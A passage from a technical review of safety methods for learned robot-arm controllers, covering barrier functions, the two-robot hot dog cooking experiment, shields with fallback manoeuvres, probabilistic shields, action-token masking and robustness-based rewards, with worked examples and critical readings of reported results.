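A method with a proof of collision avoidance still had collisions in almost a third of simulated runs. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to perception errors: the layer picked the wrong object, located it badly, or discarded so many points that the ellipsoid was too small. In each case a premise of the proof was false. They show that the barrier value stayed positive as the arm passed an obstacle, but this value is computed from the ellipsoids, so it would stay positive even if part of a real object stuck out of its ellipsoid. The method doesn't constrain the rest of the arm, so the elbow can also hit objects.

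A different kind of failure appeared on the longest tasks, where success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm to positions that were rare in the training data, such as high above the table, where the model may behave erratically and never return to its task. Hu and colleagues recommend training data that covers these positions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead builds the barrier constraints into the process that generates the model's actions. This may produce more natural detours, but they can still take the arm to positions missing from the training data.

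Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran Hu and colleagues' layer on SafeLIBERO alongside their own filter, which covers the whole arm and, after a grasp, the object in the gripper. Their filter computes a smooth barrier function from a three-dimensional map of everything in the workspace instead of fitting an ellipsoid to one obstacle.

| Filter on π0.5 | No collision | Task success | Success without collision |
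|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' layer | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm, held object ignored | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

In this comparison, the simulator gave Hu and colleagues' layer the correct name of the obstacle, yet collisions still occurred in 27 per cent of runs, so picking the wrong object cannot be the main cause. Protecting held objects added more than 14 percentage points (last two rows), which suggests that they matter a great deal. Wilkinson and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and also changed the criterion for a collision, but they report that the clear differences remain under a simpler one, which counts a collision if the obstacle moved by more than 1 mm.

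Their filter had a third as many collisions as Hu and colleagues' layer but completed fewer tasks, and the two were about equal on runs that succeeded without a collision. In some of the filter's failed runs, the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the robot needed a longer detour than a step-by-step correction can provide.

Obstacles that move expose another weakness. Park and colleagues added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that cross the robot's path in 1.5 seconds. They compared no filter, a stand-in for Hu and colleagues' layer whose ellipsoid stays where the obstacle was at the start, and their own filter, which updates the position of every object at each step. Theirs also reads the model's internal attention to work out which object the robot is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. Averaged over the four groups of tasks,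 the shares of runs with a collision were:

| Filter | Stationary obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| Ellipsoid fixed at the start | 21% | 71% |
| Positions updated at each step | 27% | 27% |

The fixed ellipsoid did slightly better with stationary obstacles because it used exact information from the simulator. Once the obstacle moved, it was hardly better than no filter, because the optimiser kept the gripper away from the obstacle's original position.

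## The cooking experiment with two robot arms

In 2019, Li and colleagues combined a knowledge base, an automaton and control barrier functions in one system and ran it on two physical robots. A seven-joint Jaco arm cooked and assembled a hot dog, and a Baxter robot served it. In *Robot Reinforcement*, Boston University's own account of the work, Sheeley calls it a proof of concept, which is fair because all the success rates come from simulation.

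### The task and the equipment

Jaco had to turn on the grill, put a sausage on it, return to its home position, wait five minutes, put the sausage in a bun, apply ketchup, turn off the grill and return home. Baxter had to serve the hot dog, but only after detecting both a hot dog and a customer. Li and colleagues built both tasks from template formulas such as "grasped" and "picked and placed", which a designer can reuse in other recipes. The resulting automata had 22 states for cooking and 8 for serving.

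A motion-capture system tracked the grill, the ketchup and three plates. A webcam with an object detector estimated whether a hot dog was ready, and a green plate in the serving region represented a customer. No sensor tracked the sausage or the bun, so the software used assumed positions for them relative to the tracked objects, based on where they started and where the robot had put them.

Under this assumption, the sausage counts as "picked and placed" once the gripper has reached a pose, closed, reached another pose, and opened. If the sausage slips out on the way, the arm can still complete these movements and satisfy the formula. Turning on the grill is different, because the state includes the measured angle of the switch.

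None of the 45 numbers in a robot's state describes the other robot's gripper, so neither controller receives the other arm's position. The robots coordinate only through the objects. For example, Baxter waits for a finished hot dog. But after applying the ketchup, Jaco still has to turn off the grill and return to its home position, and Baxter may start moving in the meantime. Whether the grippers can then collide depends on how much their permitted regions overlap.

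Those regions were an outer box around the workspace and an ellipsoid around the grill. The article does not specify which robot had to stay out of the ellipsoid, but a poster about the same project, *A Formal Methods Approach to Safe, Composable, and Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Belta, 2023), gives the rule as "Baxter, never get close to the grill". This makes sense, since Jaco could not cook if the entire grill were off limits to it.

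### Training in simulation

Li and colleagues trained both controllers only in the V-REP simulator, using proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the controller. Each controller was a neural network with four hidden layers. Before every update, the algorithm collected 50 runs, each of up to 500 steps for cooking or 300 steps for serving. Training took six hours for cooking and three for serving on a cloud machine with eight virtual processors.

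The reward at each step was the robustness of the useful automaton edge closest to being satisfied, excluding predicates the robot could not influence. For example, when the next stage was to reach a plate, the reward rose as the gripper approached it.

The starting positions of the plates and the ketchup varied between runs, but the grill stayed in place and each arm always started in the same configuration. The automaton state also varied, so Jaco could practise applying ketchup before it had learned to use the grill. For Baxter, the simulator sometimes left out the hot dog or the customer, which taught the robot when to wait.

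Because the automaton state is an input to the controller, Li and colleagues could test each stage separately. They gave Jaco 200 steps and Baxter 100 steps to complete a stage, and repeated each test 30 times:

- Jaco learned to reach a position most easily, followed by picking and placing.
- The grill switch took longer, because the arm earned a reward only when it flipped the switch. Once the arm had found the switch, it improved quickly, since the switch was always in the same place.
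- Applying ketchup took the most steps and had a lower final success rate than the other stages, because the gripper has to move and turn a long way.
- Baxter quickly learned to keep still while waiting, but needed longer to learn to pick up and place the hot dog.

Such tests show where training is stuck, so a designer can start more runs at the weak stage. But they are a poor guide to success on the whole recipe. Cooking has seven stages, not counting the wait, which the arm did not have to learn. If each stage succeeded 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole recipe would succeed only about 70 per cent of the time. The tests of the full task also allowed only 400 steps, or about 57 per learned stage.

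### Barrier values during training

To check whether the barriers worked, Li and colleagues recorded the smallest barrier value throughout training. It stayed above zero for both robots when the barriers were enforced, but without enforcement it fell below zero and then gradually rose. They plotted these values without giving numbers.

The positive values are weaker evidence than they may seem. The software calculated the gripper's path with the same linear model that the optimiser used to predict the gripper's next position, so the prediction had little chance to be wrong. When the prediction is right, the barrier condition guarantees a positive value as long as the optimiser can satisfy it at every step.

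The experiment tested whether the optimiser could do so with these regions and speed limits. It also tested constraining the gripper only by the nearest forbidden region, which could in principle have let the gripper jump into another. Neither caused a violation in this kitchen, but the experiment could not show how a real arm would depart from the linear model.

### Comparing the finished controllers

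Li and colleagues trained four versions of each controller: with the automaton's reward alone, with barriers added, with the knowledge base added, and with both. All four had the same training time and settings.

They also tried two imitation methods, using 200 demonstrations per robot recorded by steering the simulated robots by hand. Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the controller's behaviour from the demonstrations, and rewards the controller when the two are hard to tell apart.

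Each finished controller then ran 30 trials with the plates and ketchup in random positions. A trial counted as a success if its robustness with respect to the task formula was positive. The article gives the success rates only in a chart, but its text and Sheeley's account describe the main differences.

| Method | Cooking | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton reward alone | baseline | baseline |
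| Barriers added | noticeably better | noticeably better |
| Knowledge base added | better | better, by a larger amount |
| Both added | highest success rate | highest success rate |
| Behaviour cloning | failed | failed |
| GAIL | failed | slightly better than behaviour cloning |

Thirty trials can detect only large differences. If a controller's true success rate is 80 per cent, the standard error over 30 trials is about 7 percentage points, so the measured rates of two controllers near that level would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Repeating reinforcement learning with the same settings can also produce controllers of different quality, and the article does not report repeated training runs. The smaller effect of the knowledge base on cooking is therefore especially uncertain.

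It is also unclear how the cooking trials handled the wait. The article's text gives it as five minutes, but the predicate in a figure has the value 600, and Belta's poster gives 600 seconds. To fit even a five-minute wait and the cooking into 400 steps, each step would have to last more than 0.75 seconds. The trials probably shortened or skipped the wait, which is reasonable for a test of movement.

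The imitation methods were at a disadvantage because they used default settings, while the reinforcement learner had a reward that measured its distance from each target. GAIL's movements resembled the demonstrations more closely than behaviour cloning's did, but they missed the targets by too much for the robustness to become positive. The result shows that 200 demonstrations were not enough for these two methods on a long task with strict tolerances. It is weak evidence about today's vision-language-action models, which learn from far more data.

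### Why the barriers and the knowledge base helped

Li and colleagues give two reasons why barriers improved learning. An arm with barriers had to learn only the task, not which regions to avoid. Its runs also lasted longer, because a run without barriers ended at the first violation.

The second reason depends partly on the setup of the comparison. In simulation, a designer could let the arm continue after a violation, and runs without barriers would then be just as long as runs with them. Starting runs at random stages also makes short runs less of a drawback, because the arm can still practise the later stages.

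Li and Belta's earlier simulation helps separate these effects, because its runs continued after a violation. A wheeled robot had to visit several goals while staying inside a channel and avoiding moving obstacles. By the end of training, the versions with and without barriers earned similar rewards. Li and Belta then tested each version in 20 trials with the barriers on, and the robots trained with barriers succeeded more often. The others had sometimes learned to leave the channel to reach a goal or dodge an obstacle, and they tended to get stuck at the edge when the barriers prevented this.

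This suggests a third benefit of training with barriers, which is that the controller learns to finish the task despite them. In one run, the nearer of two acceptable goals lay beyond the edge of the channel. A robot that headed for the nearest goal, with a barrier correcting its actions, stopped at the edge. The trained robot turned towards the other goal and completed the task. This benefit may also have contributed to the cooking results, but it is unclear from the article whether the controllers trained without barriers had barriers during the final trials.

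The comparison also depends on how unsafe runs were scored. Sheeley writes that a run succeeded if it completed the task and stayed safe, whereas the article mentions only the task formula. The two accounts are consistent if the task formula included the safe regions, which seems likely because the version with barriers but no knowledge base must have got its constraints from somewhere. If so, some of the difference between versions may reflect runs that left the safe regions.

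Li and colleagues say the knowledge base has a larger effect on serving because it removes impossible edges from a branching automaton. This is plausible, but their grasping example shows that removing an edge doesn't always change the reward.

Let g be the gripper's opening, with "open" meaning g < 0.1 and "closed" meaning g > 0.9 as before, and let m be the margin by which the gripper is at the goal pose. The two edges out of the starting state then have these robustness values:

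- The real edge (at the goal, open, not closed): min(m, 0.1 − g, 0.9 − g), which equals min(m, 0.1 − g)
- The impossible edge (at the goal, open and closed): min(m, 0.1 − g, g − 0.9)

The second value can never exceed the first, because it is the minimum of the same two terms and a third. The reward uses the larger of the two values, so it stays the same when the knowledge base removes the impossible edge. The improvement in serving must have come from other edges or from other changes to their conditions, which the article does not identify.

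### What happened on the physical robots

Li and colleagues transferred the controllers to the physical robots without further training. They argue that the gap between simulation and reality is minimal because the controller produces only a path for the gripper, and each robot's own software works out how to move the joints. This makes the transfer easier but leaves the movement of the joints outside the safety guarantee.

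The article describes the hardware in detail and shows an example run, with the grippers' paths and the automaton's state at each transition. A video shows the controllers running on the robots. This establishes that the complete system could work outside the simulator, but not how reliably, as a comparison of the reported measurements shows.

| Measurement | In simulation | On the physical robots |
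|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 30 per finished controller | not reported |
| Success rate | plotted | not reported |
| Smallest barrier value | plotted during training | not reported |
| Distance between planned and actual path | not reported | not reported |
| Collisions or near misses | violations visible in the barrier values | not reported |

The distance between the planned and actual paths matters most for safety. The barriers constrained only the planned gripper position, so the real gripper could still leave the permitted regions if it strayed from its path. The ketchup bottle or the arm's elbow could also enter a forbidden region while the gripper stayed outside. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider the joint configuration of the real arms, and propose controlling the joints directly in future work.

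The article's guarantee also covers only the separate steps of the path. Guang Yang, who worked on the barrier software and the hardware experiments, took up this problem in his doctoral thesis, *Motion planning and control for safety-critical systems* (2020). He warns that ignoring what happens between control updates can lead to unsafe behaviour. One of his controllers calculates how soon it must update to keep the system safe in the meantime, instead of updating at a fixed rate.

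A later poster by Belta describes a task in which an arm has three seconds to pick up an object and three more to drop it in a goal region. The arm must avoid a sphere, the table and its own body. The method treats the arm's dynamics as unknown instead of assuming a fixed linear model. The poster gives no success rates for this task.

*Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) also combines temporal logic, barrier functions and reinforcement learning. Its formulas are simpler than the one for the hot dog recipe. They can only join separate "always" and "eventually" requirements, each with a time window, and have no "until", so they cannot directly express Baxter's ordering rule.

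## Shields and fallback manoeuvres

A robot can be in a state that satisfies its safety invariant but from which no action can prevent a later violation. Suppose the invariant is that an arm has not hit a wall, and the arm is moving towards the wall at 3 cells per step with 2 free cells in front of it. In each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves at the new speed. Even if it brakes at once, it moves 2 cells and ends up against the wall at a speed of 2. In the next step it has to move at least 1 more cell, so it hits the wall.

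A control barrier function rules out states in which a safety violation is unavoidable, but only if the designer has allowed for braking. Software can instead identify these states using a model of how the robot moves. A shield then blocks or replaces any action that could lead into one of them.

For this arm the calculation is short. If it brakes from speed v as hard as it can, it moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on until it stops. Its stopping distance is therefore

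(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

From a speed of 3, the arm needs 3 cells to stop, but it has only 2. An arm with speed v and d free cells can stop in time exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The states that meet this condition form a controlled-invariant set, so the arm can always stay inside it. To see this, let a moving arm in the set brake. Its speed falls to v − 1 and it has d − (v − 1) free cells left, where

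d − (v − 1) ≥ v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2

The right-hand side is the stopping distance for the new speed, so the arm is still in the set. An arm at rest can stay at rest. The set is also the largest controlled-invariant set that avoids the wall, because an arm outside it hits the wall even under full braking. The states in which the arm is at rest form a smaller controlled-invariant set, but a shield based on it would never let the arm move.

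The set determines which speeds the shield permits. After moving w cells at speed w, the arm must still be able to stop, so it needs at least w + w(w − 1)/2 = w(w + 1)/2 free cells. With 5 free cells, the shield permits a speed of 2, which needs 3 cells, but not 3, which needs 6.

### Finding the lost states by deletion

Most robots have no such simple formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that works for any LTL safety requirement. The method needs a finite model of the hazard and the requirement's safety automaton, which records whether a bad prefix has occurred. For each state and action, the model lists everything that might happen next. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety and may include outcomes that never occur in reality, but it must not omit any that do.

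The software pairs every state of the model with every state of the automaton and then deletes pairs:

1. Delete every pair in which the robot has already violated the requirement.
2. Delete every pair that has no action whose possible outcomes all remain.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

The remaining pairs form the largest controlled-invariant set of the model. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this set.

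For the arm, suppose the top speed is 3. The automaton for "never hit the wall" adds nothing to the memory, so each pair is just a number of free cells and a speed. Once step 1 has removed the collisions, step 2 proceeds as follows:

| Free cells | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kept | kept | deleted in pass 1 | deleted in pass 1 |
| 1 | kept | kept | kept | deleted in pass 1 |
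| 2 | kept | kept | kept | deleted in pass 2 |
| 3 or more | kept | kept | kept | kept |

The first pass deletes every state from which the arm hits the wall in the next step, whatever it does. The state from the opening example, with 2 free cells and a speed of 3, remains after this pass because braking does not cause an immediate collision. But braking leads to a state with 0 free cells and a speed of 2, which the first pass deleted, so the second pass deletes the opening state. A third pass finds nothing more to delete, and the result agrees with the formula.

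The same procedure handles uncertainty. Suppose a moving arm sometimes slips one cell further than its speed. Braking from speed 3 can then take (2 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 5 cells, so the procedure also removes the states with speed 3 and only 3 or 4 free cells. The arm might stop in time in most runs from those states, but the shield has to allow for the worst outcome.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the role of the automaton with a 100-litre water tank. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and after opening or closing its valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds before moving it again. The automaton keeps track of when the valve last moved. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so opening the valve may add 6 litres before the controller can close it. The shield therefore blocks opening when the level is above 93 litres. The combined model has 602 states, and the software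 computed the shield in under a second.

The shield also provably interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could cause a violation after that action. But the guarantee holds only while the real environment behaves as the model allows. If something happens that the model excludes, the construction counts this as a win for the robot, because an implication is true when its assumptions are false. The shield then permits every action from that point on. For a physical arm, an emergency stop would be a better response.

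The number of states limits the method. Dividing each joint's position and speed into only ten values each gives 100 combinations per joint, or 100⁷ = 10¹⁴ states for a seven-joint arm. A designer would have to find a much coarser model, for example one based on the distance to a person and the speed of approach, and show that it covers everything the real arm can do.

### Listing safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

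Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the controller's choice. A shield placed before it lists the permitted actions, and the controller picks from the list. The learning algorithm then works on an ordinary decision process without the unsafe actions. The usual proofs that learning converges still apply, provided the controller can observe the shield's state as well as the robot's. Many standard algorithms don't accept a list of actions that changes at every step, as this placement requires.

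A shield placed after the choice replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It works with any controller, including one that has finished training. During training, however, the algorithm has to decide what to learn from a replaced action. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 3, the shield changes it to 2, and the robot earns a reward:

- If the algorithm credits the proposed action with this reward, a speed of 3 looks as good as a speed of 2, and the controller may go on proposing it.
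- If the algorithm penalises the proposed action, the controller can learn to avoid it without the arm ever carrying it out. But nothing guarantees that it will stop proposing every unsafe action.

In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

The controller can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. In a small grid world with a moving opponent, only a learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the best path. Learners that submitted one action or received penalties found worse paths. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the learner's score, but none of the experiments used a robot arm.

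### Rules about speed, acceleration and jerk

The braking limit in the wall example came from the motors, but a braking limit can also be a rule. For example, an arm carrying a pan of hot water should not brake as hard as it can, because the water would spill. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields that enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. They calculate speed from two successive positions, acceleration from three and jerk from four.

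If the wall example also limits changes in the arm's acceleration to 1 per step, an arm that has been moving steadily at 3 can start braking immediately and needs 3 cells to stop. An arm that has just sped up from 2 to 3 must hold its speed for a step before it can brake, so it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells. With 4 free cells, only the steady arm can stop in time, although both have the same position and speed. The shield therefore also has to store the arm's last change in speed.

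Cano and colleagues prove that a shield that limits the k-th difference of position needs to store only the last k positions, and that some tasks require all k. For jerk, the third difference, the shield stores three positions, which are enough to compute the current speed and the latest acceleration.

Storing positions multiplies the number of states, since each state is now a short history. To reduce the computation, Cano and colleagues solve the rules in order. They first delete the positions from which a collision is unavoidable, then, from what remains, the histories from which speeding is unavoidable, and so on for the other rules. This gives the same shield as solving all the rules at once, with the same guarantee for the finite model.

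The test case was a vehicle moving across a grid towards a wall, with some uncertainty in each movement. On a grid of roughly 470 by 120 cells with four limits, solving the rules in order took 19 seconds and solving them together took 48. A simpler method that stores one more position timed out at 60 seconds. On a slightly longer grid only the ordered method finished, and none finished when the vehicle could also move faster. Solving in order helps less when the lower limits remove few states, and in one such case it was slower. A joint-by-joint model of an arm would have far more states than any of these grids.

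### Accepting a small risk

All these shields block an action if any possible outcome leads to a lost state. In a model with rare slips or sensor faults, this can leave the robot with no permitted action. Probabilistic shields instead block an action when its risk is too high.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the robot takes this action and then acts as safely as possible:

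risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The designer sets a threshold, such as 1 per cent, and the shield permits every action whose risk does not exceed it. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the least risky ones, even though their risk exceeds the threshold.

Their software, TempestPy, computes these risks before training and connects the shield to standard reinforcement learning programs. It can also treat other agents as opponents that always choose the worst move for the learning agent. The user must supply a finite model with its probabilities and a function that maps each observation to a state of that model. For a family of grid worlds, the software generates the model automatically.

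In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. With thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent, shielded agents had few accidents and earned high rewards early. The unshielded agent also learned to earn reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer say that the software handles only small models because it lists every state explicitly, and name automatic models for robotics simulators as future work.

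The threshold applies to each action, not to a whole run. Suppose an arm can take a shortcut that has a 1 per cent chance of a collision and otherwise leaves it perfectly safe. A 1 per cent threshold permits the shortcut every time, and after 100 shortcuts the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets a total risk budget ε for the run and gives each step t a share εₜ, with the shares adding up to at most ε. A task controller optimises reward, and a backup controller learns only to minimise the probability of a violation. The shield permits the task controller's action if the risk of taking it and then handing over to the backup is below εₜ. Otherwise the backup acts.

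The method covers every requirement whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise, which includes all LTL safety requirements. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the backup is safe enough from every starting state and the shield calculates the risks correctly. The backup need not be optimal, but a better one lets the task controller do more.

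How well the shield can calculate the risks depends on what it knows:

- If it knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
- If it estimates the probabilities from experience, the guarantee holds with high confidence once the robot has tried every action in every state often enough. The sufficient number of trials grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is how many steps ahead the shield has to check and ε′ is the error it can tolerate. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.001 and only 100 states, this is about 10 billion trials of each action in each state, before constants and logarithms.
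- If it learns the risks directly without a model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that it will calculate them correctly in the limit.

Dividing the risk budget equally among steps makes the shield very restrictive. A budget of 1 per cent over 100 steps allows a risk of only 0.01 per cent at each step. In their experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli therefore subtract only the immediate risk of each action and carry the rest forward. They compared the version of their shield that assumes known probabilities with ProbShield, an earlier method that makes the same assumption and divides the allowed risk among possible next states.

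| Simulated task | Required safety | Safety, RECREG | Safety, ProbShield | Reward, RECREG | Reward, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Each method fell short of the required safety level once, by no more than the reported margin of error, and RECREG earned more reward in every task. A version for camera images uses neural networks to predict what will happen. It had few violations in Seaquest, but its guarantee depends on accurate predictions.

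### Approving an action only if the arm can still stop

Nobody can list all the positions of a seven-joint robot arm and a person near it. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) instead describes a method that checks a single manoeuvre at each step. The arm may continue only if it could still come to a complete stop before a person could reach it.

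The controller chooses a new target for the arm's joints five times a second. A planner turns the target into an intended motion, and the shield checks this motion 250 times a second:

1. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe.
2. The shield plans the next 4 milliseconds of the intended motion followed by a full stop.
3. If the arm cannot touch a person at any point in this plan, it carries out the 4 milliseconds of intended motion.
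4. If it could, the arm carries out the stop that the shield approved in the previous step.

Every approved plan ends at rest, so the arm always has a safe way to stop. The proof is by induction over steps, like the one for the stopping distance. The shield keeps checking while the arm moves, so it can react to a person within milliseconds, long before the controller chooses a new target.

The software decides whether contact is possible by computing all the space the person's body could occupy before the arm stops. It assumes that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s and that a sensor measures the joint positions within a known error. It encloses the body and the moving arm in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, and checks whether any capsule around the body intersects one around the arm. One check takes about half a millisecond.

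Hard braking lets the arm keep moving with people closer to it. A joint moving at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs about 0.23 seconds to stop under the braking limits that Thumm and Althoff chose. In that time a person's hand can travel about 45 cm. Under the gentler limits for ordinary motion, stopping would take about 1.1 seconds and the hand could travel almost 2.3 m, so the arm would have to stop whenever anyone was in the area.

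The states with an approved stop form a controlled-invariant set, but usually not the largest one. An arm that cannot stop in time might still be able to dodge, but this shield does not include dodging as a fallback. The shield is therefore more cautious, but it does not need the deletion procedure.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a six-joint arm and a recording of a person walking up to a table and using a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach random targets. It had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of episodes without the shield and in none with it. It reached the target in about 65 per cent of episodes in both cases. About 10 per cent of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which the safety criterion permits, and about 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

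In a second experiment, the person always blocked the shortest path. The unshielded controller collided in almost every episode at first and in about a quarter of them later, and it never learned to reach its target. The shielded controller learned to go around the person.

The simulated person followed a single recording, shifted by up to 20 cm and one second, so the absence of collisions is mainly evidence that the software works as designed. The proof covers any human motion within the speed limit but assumes that the arm follows its planned motion exactly. Thumm and Althoff point to an earlier method that allows for tracking errors.

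### Contact without stopping

A shield that stops the arm before every possible contact is impractical for tasks such as handing over an object. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated collaboration tasks, therefore offers a second mode in which the arm slows to 5 mm/s before any contact instead of stopping. Contact at that speed is painless, but the arm takes two seconds to move 1 cm.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) permits faster contact by limiting collision energy. The limit depends on the body part, on how sharp the robot's surface is, and on whether the body part can move away or could be trapped. A free hand tolerates much more energy than a trapped one. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so four times the energy permits twice the speed. In tests with pendulums of various masses, the energy transferred in free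 contacts stayed below the limit. At higher speeds it stayed far below, which suggests that the method's collision model is conservative.

Stopping also interrupts the task. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a safe region around the arm's current joint positions and restricts the controller to actions that stay inside it, like a permitted list for continuous movements. The researchers tested it with two kinds of robot and three controllers, in simulation and on hardware, and report that it reduced performance less than half as much as an existing safeguard did. Its guarantee of collision avoidance is probabilistic.

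Another way to keep the arm moving is to supervise a learned motion with a controller computed by formal synthesis. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) reports no violations of position, speed or acceleration limits in 300 trials with obstacles and disturbances. If the trials were independent, this result would be consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1 per cent. The method also ran on a physical Franka arm while people pushed the arm off course by hand.

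### Constraining a model's action tokens

Some vision-language-action models generate actions the way language models generate text, as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One token might mean "move 2 cm forward". The model gives every token a probability, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. The software can therefore apply a safety rule to the probabilities before it picks a token.

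Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor (2024) applied this idea to trajectory planning in *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning*. They built signal temporal logic requirements into a transformer that generates a trajectory piece by piece, and report 74.3 per cent higher satisfaction of the requirements than with their baselines. This is an average improvement and does not guarantee that every trajectory satisfies the requirements.

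The software can either mask inadmissible tokens, which sets their probability to zero, or only make them less likely. Suppose the gripper is 9 cm from the grill and has to stay more than 5 cm away. The model is choosing among three movements towards the grill. The last column of the table shows each original probability multiplied by e^ρ, where ρ is the margin left after the movement in centimetres, and then rescaled so that the three add up to 100 per cent.

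| Movement | Margin afterwards | Original | Masked | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 4 cm | 10% | 33% | 75.9% |
| 2 cm | 2 cm | 20% | 67% | 20.5% |
| 5 cm | −1 cm | 70% | 0% | 3.6% |

Masking makes the violation impossible and keeps the relative probabilities of the other two movements, so 2 cm remains twice as likely as 0 cm. Lowering probabilities leaves a 3.6 per cent chance of a violation per choice, or about 30 per cent over ten such choices. It also favours standing still, which has the largest margin. A smaller exponent would change the model's probabilities less but make a violation more likely.

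Lowering the scores of tokens that break a rule always leaves the robot something to choose. If every token breaks the rule, for example because a person has moved the grill closer, a mask removes them all and the robot needs a fallback, whereas lowering still favours the token with the smallest violation. Lowering also suits preferences that the robot may sometimes have to give up, such as staying near the middle of its workspace.

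*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) treats the choice as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the smallest change to the model's action probabilities that achieves a required level of satisfaction of a signal temporal logic formula, and the paper gives an exact formula for the solution. The designer can set the required level separately from the model's task.

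A mask that checks only the next position has the same flaw as the invariant in the wall example, since it would let the arm reach a speed from which it cannot stop in time. To act as a shield, the mask must remove every token that leads out of a controlled-invariant set, which requires a model of the robot's motion. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that there is still little evidence for safety methods that act while a model generates its actions.

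A mask also has to account for later tokens when one action consists of several. Suppose the first token sets how far the gripper moves forward and the second sets how far it moves up. A long forward movement may be safe only if the gripper also rises over the edge of the grill. If even the largest upward movement is too small to clear the edge, the mask has to remove the token for that forward movement.

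## Training the controller to respect the invariant

A shield leaves the controller unchanged and needs a model of how the robot moves. Designers can instead change the training so that the controller itself outputs safe actions. One way is to fine-tune it on demonstrations that a monitor has checked. The other methods usually reward robustness, penalise trap states, end a run at a violation, or limit the expected cost of violations. These methods don't need a model of the robot's motion, but the robot usually has to break a rule before the algorithm can learn to follow it.

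### Rewards computed from robustness

The most direct reward is the robustness of the finished trajectory. For a safety invariant, this is the smallest margin in the run, so the reward for a 500-step run is one number that depends on a single step. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) say in *TGPO* that such rewards are too sparse for long tasks. Also, once the arm's margin has fallen to −1 cm, a second violation of the same depth does not lower the reward, so training does not discourage further violations unless they are deeper.

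To estimate robustness before the run ends, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses an interval that must contain the exact value. For "always", the upper end of the interval is the smallest margin so far.

Li and Belta used the automaton to compute a reward at every step:

reward = min(ρ(progress), c × ρ(no trap))

Here ρ(progress) is the robustness of the condition for reaching the next stage, ρ(no trap) is the margin by which the robot avoids the trap condition, and c is a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose the robot is 0.8 m short of its next goal, so ρ(progress) is −0.8. Outside the forbidden region, ρ(no trap) is positive and therefore larger than ρ(progress), so the reward is −0.8 whether the robot is 3 m or 3 mm from the region. This explains Li and Belta's remark that the robot has to explore the trap state to learn.

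Even entering the region may not change the reward. If the robot is 0.1 m inside and c is 1, the safety term is −0.1 and the reward is still −0.8. The violation affects the reward only if c is greater than 8, so the designer still has to choose the size of a penalty.

A reward that falls before the robot reaches the boundary would give an earlier warning. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) first constructs a tube through space and time such that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. The reward is highest at the centre of the tube and falls towards the wall. But when the tube's cross-section is a box, the reward adds the margins in each direction. With equal weights, a robot 10 cm inside the tube horizontally but 4 cm outside it vertically still earns +6.

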